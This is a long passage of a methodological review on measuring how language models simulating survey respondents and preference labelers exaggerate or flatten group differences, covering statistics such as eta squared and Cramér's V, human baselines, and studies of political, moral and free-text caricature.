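"Flattening" can also mean that the groups themselves become too similar, which does conflict with exaggeration on the same question. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), four models estimated how acceptable people in 90 societies find everyday behavior. The standard deviation between societies in the models' estimates was less than half the measured one. The models estimated each society's average instead of playing individual people, so there was no within-group spread to measure. A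 developer who reads that a model flattens groups therefore needs to know which kind of variation was missing, because adding variety within groups would not restore differences between them.

### Answers without a scale

Averages make no sense when the options have no natural order, such as a choice among four candidate answers. Cramér's V measures how strongly group and answer are associated without assigning numbers to the options. It starts from a table that counts how often each group chose each option. The chi-squared statistic, χ², sums up how far these counts are from those expected if group and answer were unrelated. Then

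V = √(χ² / (n × m))

where n is the number of answers and m is the number of groups or the number of options, whichever is smaller, minus 1. V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest possible one. Chen and colleagues report the difference ΔV = V(model) − V(human) alongside Δη², to check that their result does not depend on how they numbered the options.

V also rises both when groups move apart and when their members become more alike, so it needs to be reported with the same two measures. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) measures the gap with total variation distance, the share of a group that would have to change their answers to match the whole population. On a question about worry over bills, the population split 34, 40 and 26 percent between "a lot", "a little" and "not at all", while people earning $100,000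 or more split 12, 43 and 45 percent. The distance is 22 percent. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers it was 55 percent, with the difference in roughly the right direction.

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) measures the spread of a group's answers with the variation ratio, the share of the group that did not give its most common answer. The ratio is 0 when everyone agrees.

### Best guess or draw

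All these measures depend on each simulated answer representing one person's answer. If the model instead gives its best guess about a typical member of the group, its answers will score as caricatures even when its estimates of the share of the group that gives each answer are exactly right.

Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another prefer answer A to answer B. If the groups are the same size, the variance between them is 0.1² = 0.01 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so η² is 0.04. A perfectly informed model that always gives each group's most common answer will choose A for everyone in the first group and B for everyone in the second, so its η² is 1. If the model instead drew each answer at random with the correct probabilities, its η² would be about 0.04, as among real people.

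Statisticians encounter the same problem when they fill in missing data. In the textbook section *Ad-hoc solutions*, a regression predicts missing ozone readings from sunlight. Each prediction is the best available, but the predictions all lie exactly on a line, so they vary too little and exaggerate the relationship between sunlight and ozone. Adding a random error of realistic size to each prediction corrects both problems.

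The wording of a prompt can cause the same confusion. Chen and colleagues told models to "predict how this specific person would answer", which is a request for a best guess. They argue that the choice of prompt does not distort Δη² because they compute it identically for humans and models, but the 60/40 example shows that the prompt can distort it. Processing the predictions afterward can have the same effect. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) converted predicted probabilities to yes or no answers at a cutoff of 0.5 before measuring variation within groups, so a group whose members all had a predicted 60 percent chance of saying yes would become unanimous.

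Some elicitation formats avoid the problem better than others:

- **Group shares.** Rennard and Xypolopoulos had models distribute 1,000 hypothetical people with a given profile across the options. This is the clearest request for shares. A developer who needs individual labels can draw them from the result.
- **A probability for each option.** A model can also state probabilities for a single profile. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) averages such statements over many profiles and compares the result with a count of single choices.
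- **Token probabilities.** Bang and colleagues read the probabilities that their two open models assigned to the option numbers and drew one answer from them. These can differ from stated probabilities, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures how often the two disagree even about the most likely answer.
- **Repeated role-play.** Sampling one answer at a time works only if the model varies its answers enough. When Suchecki and Florès repeated their questions to GPT-5-mini, the variation between runs was only 12 percent of the human variation that the profiles left unexplained.

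Whatever the format, the calculation must keep the whole distribution, because reducing it to its average or most likely option turns it back into a single best guess. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested fourteen models that returned a probability for every point on a rating scale. Rounding the averages to get answers produced a match with the human distributions of 0.59 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Drawing answers at random from the same probabilities raised the match to 0.83 to 0.96. However, each draw was independent of the person's other answers, so the pattern of correlations between questions got worse for every model. A developer should therefore choose the format and the processing before seeing any scores.

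Always choosing the most likely answer does not explain all the exaggeration in published results. When Bang and colleagues instead sampled answers from the open models' probabilities, party still explained 2.5 to 4.3 times as much variance as it did among real people.

For training labels, sampling from the predicted distribution of preferences is usually better than always choosing the most likely one. A reward model needs to learn what share of people prefer each answer, and always choosing the most likely preference turns a 60 percent preference into a unanimous one. An assistant that can show a user only one answer should still show the one that user is most likely to prefer.

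### Matching questions and respondents

An audit starts with real respondents who have answered the questions of interest. Suchecki and Florès built each of their 14,000 simulated users from the recorded attributes of one real person, then compared the simulated user's answers with that person's on 15 other questions. No model wrote any part of the profiles, because a model's additions could have made them more coherent, and so more predictive, than real people.

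Matching also keeps group sizes the same in the human and simulated data, which matters because η² depends on them. If churchgoers made up 10 percent of the sample in the first example instead of half, η² would fall from 0.10 to 0.04, even with the same gap and spread. Suchecki and Florès used 500 real and 500 simulated people per country. Chen and colleagues spread their simulated respondents across education and race to cover every combination, but took the human η² from the full survey. Part of their index for education and race may therefore reflect differences in group size.

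The questions should be typical of those the labels will cover. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behavior, has a split with questions chosen because groups answer them differently. That split is useful for testing whether a model reproduces real differences, but it leaves out questions on which groups agree and a model could show a false difference. Selecting for large gaps also favors questions on which the human gap was large partly by chance, which makes a simulation look less exaggerated than it is.

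### The human floor

Two samples of real people will also differ somewhat. This difference is the human floor, and a developer can estimate it by randomly splitting a survey's respondents into two halves and comparing them. In the surveys of Bang and colleagues, the party gap in one half was 0.98 to 1.09 times that in the other, and the variance share was 1.01 to 1.20 times as large. A simulated variance share 1.2 times the human one would therefore be weak evidence of exaggeration. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) also compares its simulated respondents with a split human sample, and keeps the sign of each group difference so that reversals remain visible.

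The two halves need to be about as large as the simulated sample, because small samples inflate η². If group membership has no effect at all, the expected value is

η² by chance = (number of groups − 1) / (number of respondents − 1)

With 100 respondents, the share of variance expected by chance is 1 percent for two groups, 6 percent for seven and 63 percent for 63. A comparison of 63 countries therefore needs far more than the 100 or so simulated respondents per question that Chen and colleagues used. This problem does not affect their result for political views and gender roles, because a variance share of 60 percent or more is far above what seven categories produce by chance.

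Suchecki and Florès avoid the inflation by fitting a regression on some respondents and measuring how much variance it explains among the others. Noise in the human data can also have the opposite effect, by making real groups look more different than they are. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this noise, their ratios of simulated to human variation rose from 0.43–0.49 to 0.47–0.54.

### A baseline without AI

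A language model is useful for simulating individuals only if it predicts their answers better than a simple table does. Chen and colleagues used such a table as their lookup baseline. Its prediction for an American is the most common answer among real people with the same education, race, sex and political views. If there are fewer than 20 of them, it uses only education and race, and if there are still too few, it uses everyone. The researchers built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on the other half, so nobody's own answer was used to predict it. The table was right 58.9 percent of the time, and none of the four language models did better.

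An accuracy or a correlation is hard to interpret without such a baseline. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.70 to 0.73 but acknowledges that it has no baseline and so cannot compare them with simpler methods.

The lookup table also caricatures people, however, because it gives everyone in a cell the same answer. A second version should draw each answer at random, in proportion to the shares of human answers in the cell. This version reproduces the human gaps and spreads, apart from sampling error and differences lost when small cells are merged, but it is less accurate. In a group that splits 60/40, always giving the more common answer is right 60 percent of the time, while drawing at random this way is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. A developer who picks the most accurate labeling model may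 therefore pick the one that stereotypes most.

Scoring probabilities instead of single answers removes this incentive. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. In the 60/40 group, a forecast of 60 percent for the more common answer has an average loss of 0.67, a forecast of 50 percent has 0.69, and a forecast of 95 percent has 1.23. An overconfident forecast can therefore score worse than a coin toss even when it favors the more common answer. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė applied a similar score to their fourteen models, and all of them forecast people's answers worse than a table of how other respondents had answered, which ignored the profile.

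### Intervals and many comparisons

A bootstrap shows how much a result depends on who happened to be in the sample. It draws respondents at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, recomputes every measure, and repeats this several hundred times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval. The bootstrap should draw people rather than single answers, because one person's answers are related, and each person should be drawn together with their matched simulated user. When the human gap is close to zero, the gap ratio becomes unstable and the difference in points is more informative.

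Small samples inflate η², and bootstrapping does not correct this. Generating more simulated users only narrows the interval around a biased value, which is why *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) widens the intervals it computes from simulated answers.

An interval also doesn't account for changes in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options, about 10 percent of two Claude models' answers on American attitudes changed, compared with 1 to 3 percent between identical runs. A developer should therefore repeat the audit with the order reversed. The developer should also report how many outputs were unusable, because 85 percent of one small model's stated probabilities on international values were invalid.

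An audit of 40 questions and 5 attributes involves 200 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 10 would look significant even if the simulation were perfect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank / 200. The comparison with that p-value and all those ranked before it count as findings. In Chen and colleagues, this correction did not change the number of significant results for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

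### Choices between two answers

For preference labels, each group has a share p that chooses answer A. The group gap is the difference between the two shares, and the within-group spread is √(p(1 − p)). With two equal groups and an overall share p̄,

η² = (p₁ − p₂)² / (4p̄(1 − p̄))

and V is the square root of η². In the earlier example of Texan women, the real shares were 60 and 45 percent and the simulated ones 95 and 20 percent. The gap ratio is 75 / 15 = 5, and η² rises from 0.02 to 0.58. The spread among churchgoers falls from 0.49 to 0.22.

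The spread here depends only on the share, so a group always becomes more uniform as its share moves toward 0 or 100 percent, even if the gap between groups stays the same. If the simulated shares were 95 and 80 percent, the gap would still be 15 points, but η² would more than double, to 0.05. The simulation would then overstate how much everyone likes the answer without overstating how much the groups differ.

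The choice of which answer to call A is arbitrary, so positive and negative gaps can cancel out when a developer averages them over many answer pairs. Averaging the absolute gaps prevents this but counts noise as a difference. With 50 people per group and no real disagreement between the groups, the average absolute gap is still about 8 points, and only a comparison with the human floor shows that this gap is noise. A developer can instead label the answers by a feature, such as whether they mention religion, and measure how often each group prefers the answer with that feature.

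The harder requirement is human data in which many people from each group judge the same pair of answers, which existing collections such as PRISM rarely have. With 200 people per group, the 95 percent interval for a gap between two groups is about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, so an audit of 40 answer pairs with two groups of this size would cost at least $16,000.

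## Political and value questions: simulated and real answers compared

Much of the direct evidence of exaggeration comes from political and social surveys, in which thousands of people answer the same questions and also state their age, education and politics. Early simulations of these surveys gave mixed results. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the profiles of American respondents. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) reports that the resulting "silicon samples" reproduced the answers of different subgroups. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues had a model rate political groups in the role of respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters. According to *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), the average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated subgroups were more partisan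 than the real subgroups. The average can still look right because exaggerations on the two sides cancel out.

### Banks, gender roles and the typical question

Chen and colleagues took 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey. The American profiles gave age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The international profiles gave age group, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in a city or the countryside, but nothing about politics. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B each answered in two formats, choosing one option under a single-answer prompt and giving a probability for every option under a distribution prompt.

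The most extreme result concerns trust in banks. Among real Americans, political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in the people who run banks, and the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13 to 24 percent across seven categories of political views. In the simulated answers, political views explained up to 67 percent of the variation. Unlike the division over gender roles, which the models also exaggerated, this one barely exists among real Americans. If a labeling model does the same when comparing two answers about where to keep one's savings, it will choose based on the profile's politics, even though politics hardly matters on this subject.

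Typical differences were much smaller. The median stereotyping index (the simulated variance share minus the human one) was between about 0.03 and 0.14, depending on the model, survey and format. At those values, an attribute that explains 5 percent of the variation among real people would explain 8 to 19 percent in the simulation. Because the index needs answers on an ordered scale, the American medians come from only three questions, about happiness, gender roles and banks, and two of these also produced the extreme examples.

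Cramér's V has no such restriction and covers all ten American questions. In Sonnet's single answers, V exceeded its value among real people by a median of 0.15, and the excess was statistically clear in 22 of 40 combinations of question and attribute. Exaggeration is common on American questions, but a developer should not assume it for any particular one. The international results look more uniform, with a clear excess in 31 of 32 combinations for Sonnet, but many of these compare countries, and the simulated samples were far too small for that.

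Asking for probabilities instead of single answers made the simulated population as a whole much more realistic. Chen and colleagues measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. On American questions, the divergence fell from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02. The effect on group differences was less consistent. Llama-3.3-70B's stereotyping index on the international questions fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but Sonnet's stayed at 0.10 to 0.11, and on American questions Sonnet's rose from 0.08 to 0.10. A good match to the whole population is therefore weak evidence that the differences between groups are accurate.

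### Wrong individuals and wrong groups

Exaggerated group differences did not help the models predict individuals. On the American questions, none of them beat the lookup table of real answers, while a logistic regression on the same demographic details did, with 62.2 percent accuracy. On the international questions, the table predicted 38.8 percent of answers exactly and the models between 17 and 28 percent. Many of those questions use a ten-point scale, which makes exact matches rare, but all four models also had a larger average error than the table. Sonnet's was 1.84 scale points, compared with 1.74 for the table, so many of its misses must have been small.

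Every model exaggerated the gap between the highest and lowest groups. The median ratio of the simulated gap to the human gap ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 on American questions and from 2.0 to 4.7 on international ones. Sonnet was in the lower half of both ranges, but it often ranked the wrong group highest. It also produced a false difference, by the thresholds given earlier, in 28 percent of the international cases. The rate reached 41 percent for Haiku and Llama-3.3-70B.

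These error rates include some noise. Suppose 20 percent of every group would give a certain answer, and 100 simulated respondents are split evenly among seven political categories. Even in a perfect simulation, the highest and lowest categories would differ by about 29 points on average, which is above the 25-point threshold for a false difference. Chance would also often rank the wrong group highest. Chance cannot explain the largest errors, but it makes the overall rates hard to interpret without knowing the error rates for human samples of the same size.

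*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a human baseline for the direction of group differences. When the respondents to American opinion surveys were split into two halves, the halves agreed on the direction of a group difference 95 percent of the time. Language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got the direction right 57 to 70 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Models of this size therefore make more errors of direction than differences between human samples would explain.

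Larger models did not eliminate stereotyping. Chen and colleagues' data allow four comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, each giving single answers. The larger model predicted individuals more accurately in three comparisons but had the higher stereotyping index in all four. These models are now old, but in Bang and colleagues' surveys, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variance in simulated answers as in real people's answers, and the highest figure came from GPT-6.1-Sol, a frontier model they queried in October 2026.

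### Which political details make simulated partisans extreme

Michailidis and colleagues tested which ways of expressing a person's politics in a profile matter. They turned the answers of ANES respondents from 2020 into profiles of simulated social media users. Each full profile included a party label ("You are a strong Democrat"), a past vote, and lists of groups and people that the user loves or hates. The lists came from ratings between 0 and 100. Ratings of 10 or less became "hate", ratings of 90 or more became "love", and the profiles omitted ratings in between. The researchers then removed these three kinds of statement one after another. Every version kept the demographics, interests, most important issues and a description such as "slightly liberal".

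Before any interaction, each simulated user rated both parties, judged the character of their members and said whom they would follow. Then 500 of them used a simulated platform similar to Twitter, where they could repost messages, share news and follow each other.

| Statements removed | Difference in ratings of own and other party | Character judgments and stated wish to follow | Follows across party lines on the platform |
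|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points above the survey | Strongest preference for own party | Almost none |
| Loves and hates | Matches the survey | No change | No change |
| Loves and hates, party label | Below the survey | Weaker preference | Close to real networks for Republicans |
| Loves and hates, party label, past vote | Below the survey | Weaker still | Close to real networks for both parties |

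Each kind of profile statement mainly affected the answers that resembled it. The lists of loves and hates, which restate ratings, inflated the ratings, and the party label determined judgments about party members. With the full profile, every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. The ANES has no matching character questions, but such unanimity is implausible among real voters.

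No version of the profile was right on every measure. When the profile left out the lists, the ratings matched the survey, but the network stayed segregated. When it left out all three kinds of statement, 46 percent of simulated Democrats said they would follow a Republican, whereas a study of real Twitter users found that 33 percent of liberals followed conservatives. The 33 percent is a rough benchmark because the study covered people who follow politicians, and those people are probably more partisan than most.

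Removing political statements from only the short public biographies that users saw of each other made little difference, so the segregation came mainly from each user's own profile. Adding a sentence about loving or hating soccer did not reduce political polarization either. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that surveys are part of the problem, because they record a person's position on every issue but not how much the person cares about it. In a profile, each of these positions becomes a standing instruction. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, but three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini, behaved similarly.

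### Studies that found too little difference

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite problem in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* They conclude that models make groups that are very different in reality answer too much alike. They looked for pairs of groups, each defined by up to four attributes, that disagree strongly in real life about politics, moral dilemmas or the look of websites. They then measured whether the pairs that disagreed most in real life also disagreed most in simulation. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30, where 1 would mean a perfect correspondence.

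The correlations show that the models misjudge which groups disagree most, but they show little about how much the groups disagree. For example, if three pairs of groups differ by 30, 35 and 40 points in real answers and by 80, 75 and 70 points in simulated ones, the correlation is −1, which does not reflect that every simulated gap is far too large. Choosing only pairs that disagree strongly also lowers the correlation, because their human gaps cover a narrow range and, among small groups, some of the largest gaps are large only by chance.

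Bhattacharyya and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations while they answered in different roles. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between profiles fell from 14.4 when they gave only age and gender to 5.9 when they included three more attributes, a drop the paper calls persona manifold collapse. In the base model, before instruction tuning, the distance fell from 9.1 to 6.0. The drop was larger in the tuned model because it had separated the short profiles more sharply. This pattern is compatible with exaggeration in short demographic profiles, although it concerns activations rather than answers. Simulated users defined by age and gender also predicted the success of marketing emails more accurately than detailed customer profiles did, at 70 percent compared with 59 percent.

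The strongest evidence against political caricature comes from moral questions. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each, ranging from age and political ideology to hobbies and physical appearance. Eight models took on these profiles and rated 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. Political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variation in any model's answers, little more than the 0.35 percent or so that five categories of ideology would explain by chance in a sample this size. For 17 of the scenarios, one small model gave the same rating under every profile.

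Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to these scenarios, so it is unknown how much of the variation in answers ideology should have explained. If real liberals and conservatives disagree about the scenarios, the models missed that difference; otherwise, the models were right about the groups and wrong only where they gave everyone the same answer.

On a personality questionnaire, the same models exaggerated the differences between profiles. Each profile assigned a low, neutral or high level of every trait, and Xiao and colleagues compared the high and low groups using Cohen's d, a form of the standardized gap. In five of the eight models, d was between 7.7 and 13.7. They compared this with typical human group differences of 0.1 to 0.5, but those human groups weren't defined by their level of the trait. A fairer comparison is with the top and bottom thirds of real people on a trait, who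 differ by about 4.1 if scores follow a normal curve. By that standard, two of the models, at 4.1 and 4.2, were about right and five still exaggerated greatly. The answers of a single simulated population can therefore depend too much on one part of a profile and hardly at all on another.

### Explanations for the conflict

A party label clearly strengthens political differences, as the social media simulations show, but exaggeration also occurs without one. Chen and colleagues' international profiles contained no political information, and the gaps were still too large. Stating someone's politics does not always produce exaggeration either. Xiao and colleagues stated an ideology in every profile and found almost no effect on moral answers.

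Simulated voters seem to be especially inaccurate on questions about political opponents. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) compared 526 American voters with simulated counterparts before and after both received the same balanced briefing. The real voters became slightly less hostile toward the other party, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, by 0.50 points. GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on four of the five questions about the other party but on only 12 of 47 policy questions. However, five questions is a small sample, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Replacing the briefing with articles on subjects such as the history of pasta made GPT-5.1's voters 0.75 points less hostile, so the text in the prompt can shift answers even when it contains no arguments. The experiment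 also measures changes of opinion, which could be wrong even if the starting opinions were right.

Outside politics, simulated group differences can be about the right size. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had them complete questionnaires about work. Changing only whether the profile described a manager moved the models' answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, while real managers and non-managers differed by 0.46. For education, the simulated difference was 0.33 and the real one 0.44. The human differences are uncertain because there were only 263 employees, but there is no sign of the twofold to fourfold inflation that Chen and colleagues found.

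Simulations can also be wrong about everyday subjects, however. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, one question asked how long people keep their windows open. Simulated Black respondents kept them open for less time than simulated white respondents, by 0.41 standard deviations. Among real respondents, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations in the other direction. The simulation also missed nearly all of a real difference between city and county residents.

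Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose that whether a profile helps depends on how much people disagree. A model's default answer tends toward the majority view, so on a question where nearly everyone agrees, a profile can only push it away from the right answer. This could explain some false differences. It fits the bank question less well, because people differ in their confidence in banks, though not along political lines.

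Differences between models affect the size of the problem but do not explain the conflicting findings. Llama-3.1-8B was tested in both Chen and colleagues' surveys and Xiao and colleagues' moral scenarios. It slightly exaggerated group differences in the surveys, with a median index of about 0.03, while ideology had almost no effect on its answers in the moral scenarios. The larger Llama and Qwen models also appear in studies on both sides of the debate.

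**The measure.** Some of the conflict disappears once spread and gap are separated. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated answers to World Values Survey questions kept only about 24 percent of the real standard deviation, which looks like strong evidence of flattening. The measures defined earlier show what this implies for groups:

gap ratio = total spread ratio × √(η²(model) / η²(human))

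The simulated η² cannot exceed 1, so with a total spread ratio of 0.24, the gap ratio is at most 0.24 / √η²(human). If group membership explains 10 percent of the human variation, the simulated gap is at most 0.76 times the real one, even when the group determines every simulated answer. If it explains 1.5 percent, as political views do for confidence in banks, the simulated gap can be almost twice the real one. A simulation with too little variety can therefore exaggerate minor divisions even while it understates larger ones.

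Zhou and colleagues inserted single traits into long profiles and found that, in base models, a trait kept only 2 to 10 percent of the effect it had on its own. This dilution could explain why ideology had so little influence as one of 26 attributes. But profile length alone isn't a sufficient explanation, because the 31 attributes in Suchecki and Florès's profiles still explained most of the variation in simulated answers.

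How the profiles were built probably also matters. Xiao and colleagues combined attributes by sampling, so a conservative profile was not much more likely than a liberal one to be rural or religious. In profiles of real people these attributes go together, so the variance share of political views includes some of the influence of the others. A developer who samples attributes separately may therefore measure little stereotyping by any one attribute, although the same model would show more with realistic profiles.

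The results suggest that a model is most likely to exaggerate when a short or realistic profile contains something the model associates with the question, whether or not that association holds among real people. Nobody has yet tested this directly by giving the same models the same questions with profiles of different lengths and compositions, and comparing the results with human answers to each question.

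### How far one measurement carries over

A developer who has measured exaggeration in one labeling model may want to rely on that result after switching to another. Zhou and colleagues tested a related kind of reuse with 57 attributes and seven pairs of small open models, each made up of a base model and a further-trained version. They gave a model two prompts that differed in one attribute, such as high or low risk tolerance, and measured how much the odds of its answer shifted.

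Further training multiplied the average strength of these shifts by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the pair. It also affected attributes unevenly. In OLMo-3, one stage of training strengthened the shifts for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened those for gender in all three tasks. A developer therefore cannot infer the effect of one identity cue from that of another.

The researchers then used the pattern of changes from one pair of models to predict the changes in another. In 40 of 42 attempts, this pattern, rescaled to fit the new pair, predicted worse than a single multiplier for all attributes. The pattern also carried over poorly within a pair when the prompt was reworded. In all six pairs tested, measuring the pattern again gave better predictions than reusing the old one. Replacing only the examples in the prompt often worsened the predictions less.

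A strong reaction to profiles is also a poor reason to choose a labeling model. In six of eight comparisons on American opinion surveys, the version that reacted more strongly matched the real answers less well. That version had always received further training, so the worse match could be due to the strong reaction or to something else about the training. Still, a developer who picks a model because its simulated users differ clearly from one another may be picking one that exaggerates those differences.

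## Religion, emotion and personal voice in simulated people

Multiple-choice surveys miss some kinds of exaggeration. A simulated churchgoer may pick the same option as a real one but mention her faith in a comment about car repairs. Such habits show only in free text, such as self-descriptions, statements of feeling and interview answers. Free text also matters for preference labels, because many pipelines have a model write a fuller profile of the user, or a critique from the user's point of view, before an answer is chosen.

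### A test for caricature in free text

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed a test that needs no human data. They call a text a caricature if it plays up the features that mark a group at the expense of the topic. GPT-4 wrote online forum comments as a member of one of 14 groups, which differed in race, gender, age or politics. The researchers collected 100 comments for each combination of group and topic. For a nonbinary person writing about cars, the test works as follows:

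1. Collect two sets of default comments. In one, "a person" writes about cars. In the other, a nonbinary person writes without a topic, which shows what GPT-4 produces when it has only the group to go on.
2. Check whether the nonbinary person's comments about cars differ from the default person's. A classifier learns from 80 percent of the comments and guesses the source of the rest. If its accuracy is near 50 percent, the two sets look the same, so the comments are not a caricature and the test ends.
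3. Measure whether the comments lean toward the group or the topic. A program finds the words that are significantly more common in one default set than in the other, such as "gender" and "identity" for the nonbinary person. It converts both word lists into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The difference between the two averages gives an axis that runs from the topic to the group.

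The exaggeration score is the position of the comments on this axis:

exaggeration = (c − c_topic) / (c_group − c_topic)

Here c is the average cosine similarity between the comments and the axis, c_topic is that average for the default person's comments about cars, and c_group is that average for the nonbinary person's comments without a topic. If c were 0.1, c_topic −0.2 and c_group 0.4, the score would be 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. The score is 0 when the comments are as much about cars as the default person's, and 1 when they are as much about the group as they would be without a topic.

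The classifier could distinguish almost every group from the default, "a person". Only men and women on the forum were fairly hard to tell from the default. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the forum with an interview on 30 opinion questions, the classifier's average accuracy was above 95 percent for all groups.

The exaggeration score varied more. On the forum, it was highest for simulations of nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative people. In the interviews, the top five were the same except that 80-year-olds replaced Black people. One simulated nonbinary guitarist wrote that music "transcends the limits of gender". A simulated nonbinary car owner looked for a gender-neutral design, while a simulated man writing about cars was simply pleased with his Ford Mustang.

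Broad, uncontroversial topics had the highest scores, led by health, philosophy and religion, education, relationships, and finance. The score fell as a topic became more specific, for example from "health" to a question about the best thing someone did for their mental health in a dark period. Diane's question is about a relationship, but it concerns one brother and one holiday, so answers to it should contain fewer generalities about churchgoers.

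The test shows that GPT-4 gives some groups a stereotyped voice, but it does not show that the voice is exaggerated. Real nonbinary people may also mention gender more often than others do, and judging whether GPT-4 overdoes it would require comparing its comments with theirs. The test can also miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women praised their new vacuum cleaners when the prompt gave no topic, but women had low exaggeration scores because they kept to the topic when the prompt gave one.

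### Simulated and real self-descriptions

A related method identifies marked words, which are significantly more common in texts about one group than in texts about a reference group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to self-descriptions that five open models wrote as members of 15 groups, with white people and men as the reference. The marked words included "faith" for Middle Eastern men and women, "resilience" for Black men and women, and "gender" and "identity" for nonbinary people.

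The models sometimes responded in another language when simulating Hispanic people, although every prompt was in English. One model wrote 99 percent of its Hispanic self-descriptions in another language when the prompt began with a phrase like "Think of a Hispanic woman", but none when the prompt presented the same facts as an interviewer's questions and a person's answers. The interview format also reduced marked words in all five models, as did replacing the group label with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". However, the models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans as a sign that the person lived in France.

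Lutz and colleagues show that the models' language was stereotyped. They also argue that race and gender alone rarely distinguish how people describe themselves, but they had no self-descriptions by real people to test this.

In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans to answer six questions about themselves in writing, including how they spend an average day and what values guide their decisions. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as people with matching demographics. Real people of every race wrote mostly about work, family and daily life. The simulated people wrote about "heritage", "resilience" and, if they were Hispanic, their "abuela" (grandmother). They also sounded happier. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, simulated Hispanic people averaged 0.81 and real ones 0.48.

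The researchers measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between two texts from the same group. A second measure, which they call novelty, compares that figure with the average difference between texts from all groups. It is close to 0 if a writer's race makes little difference to the text, so "separation" describes it better. These are the results when the prompt gave only a race:

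| Group | Diversity, real | Diversity, simulated | Separation, real | Separation, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.91 | 1.10 | 0.015 | 0.334 |
| Asian | 1.86 | 1.11 | 0.036 | 0.290 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.97 | 1.19 | 0.051 | 0.246 |
| Black | 1.88 | 1.39 | 0.015 | 0.172 |
| White | 1.92 | 1.68 | 0.007 | 0.060 |

The simulated groups are exaggerated compared with human ones, because members of each group are too alike and the groups are too far apart. Adding age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status to the prompt lowered the average separation from 0.45 to 0.31, which is still nearly three times the human figure of 0.11. Part of the difference may come from the task, because the prompt told the models their race, while the survey did not ask people to write as members of a racial group. However, prompts used for labeling also tell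 models their race.

A stereotype can also replace a real difference. The ten most distinctive words of the Hispanic participants included "lord" and "god", while the simulated list had "salsa" and "arroz" (rice) but no religious words. With only 21 Hispanic participants, one or two devout writers could account for the religious words in the real list.

### What experienced interviewers noticed

Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Simulacrum of Stories*, asked 19 qualitative researchers to repeat interviews from their own studies, with GPT-4 Turbo playing the participant. At first, many were surprised by how closely the answers matched what real participants had told them, but problems appeared over several questions. One researcher gave the model a detailed profile and complained that it "repeated the persona back to me". Another simulated participant began an answer with "Being non-binary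 and Black, it is crucial for me". The researchers pointed out that real participants do not always explain their experiences through their identity.

One study compared two simulated students admitted to an Ivy League university. The first was an 18-year-old, low-income Latina from Texas whose parents had not attended college. The second student's profile gave no demographic details. The first student's answers focused on what her community lacked, while the second student's described early preparation and a supportive family. The Latina student's profile also included her income and her parents' education, so ethnicity alone may not explain the contrast.

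The interviewers also said the simulated answers lacked the tangents, specific incidents and strong feelings of real conversations. One had interviewed a participant who cried over the loss of her son and husband, and found nothing comparable in the simulated answers. These are expert impressions, not measurements, and the researchers knew they were talking to a model. The suggested prompt also asked for detailed answers with anecdotes, which may have made the answers wordier.

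### Speaking as an outsider would

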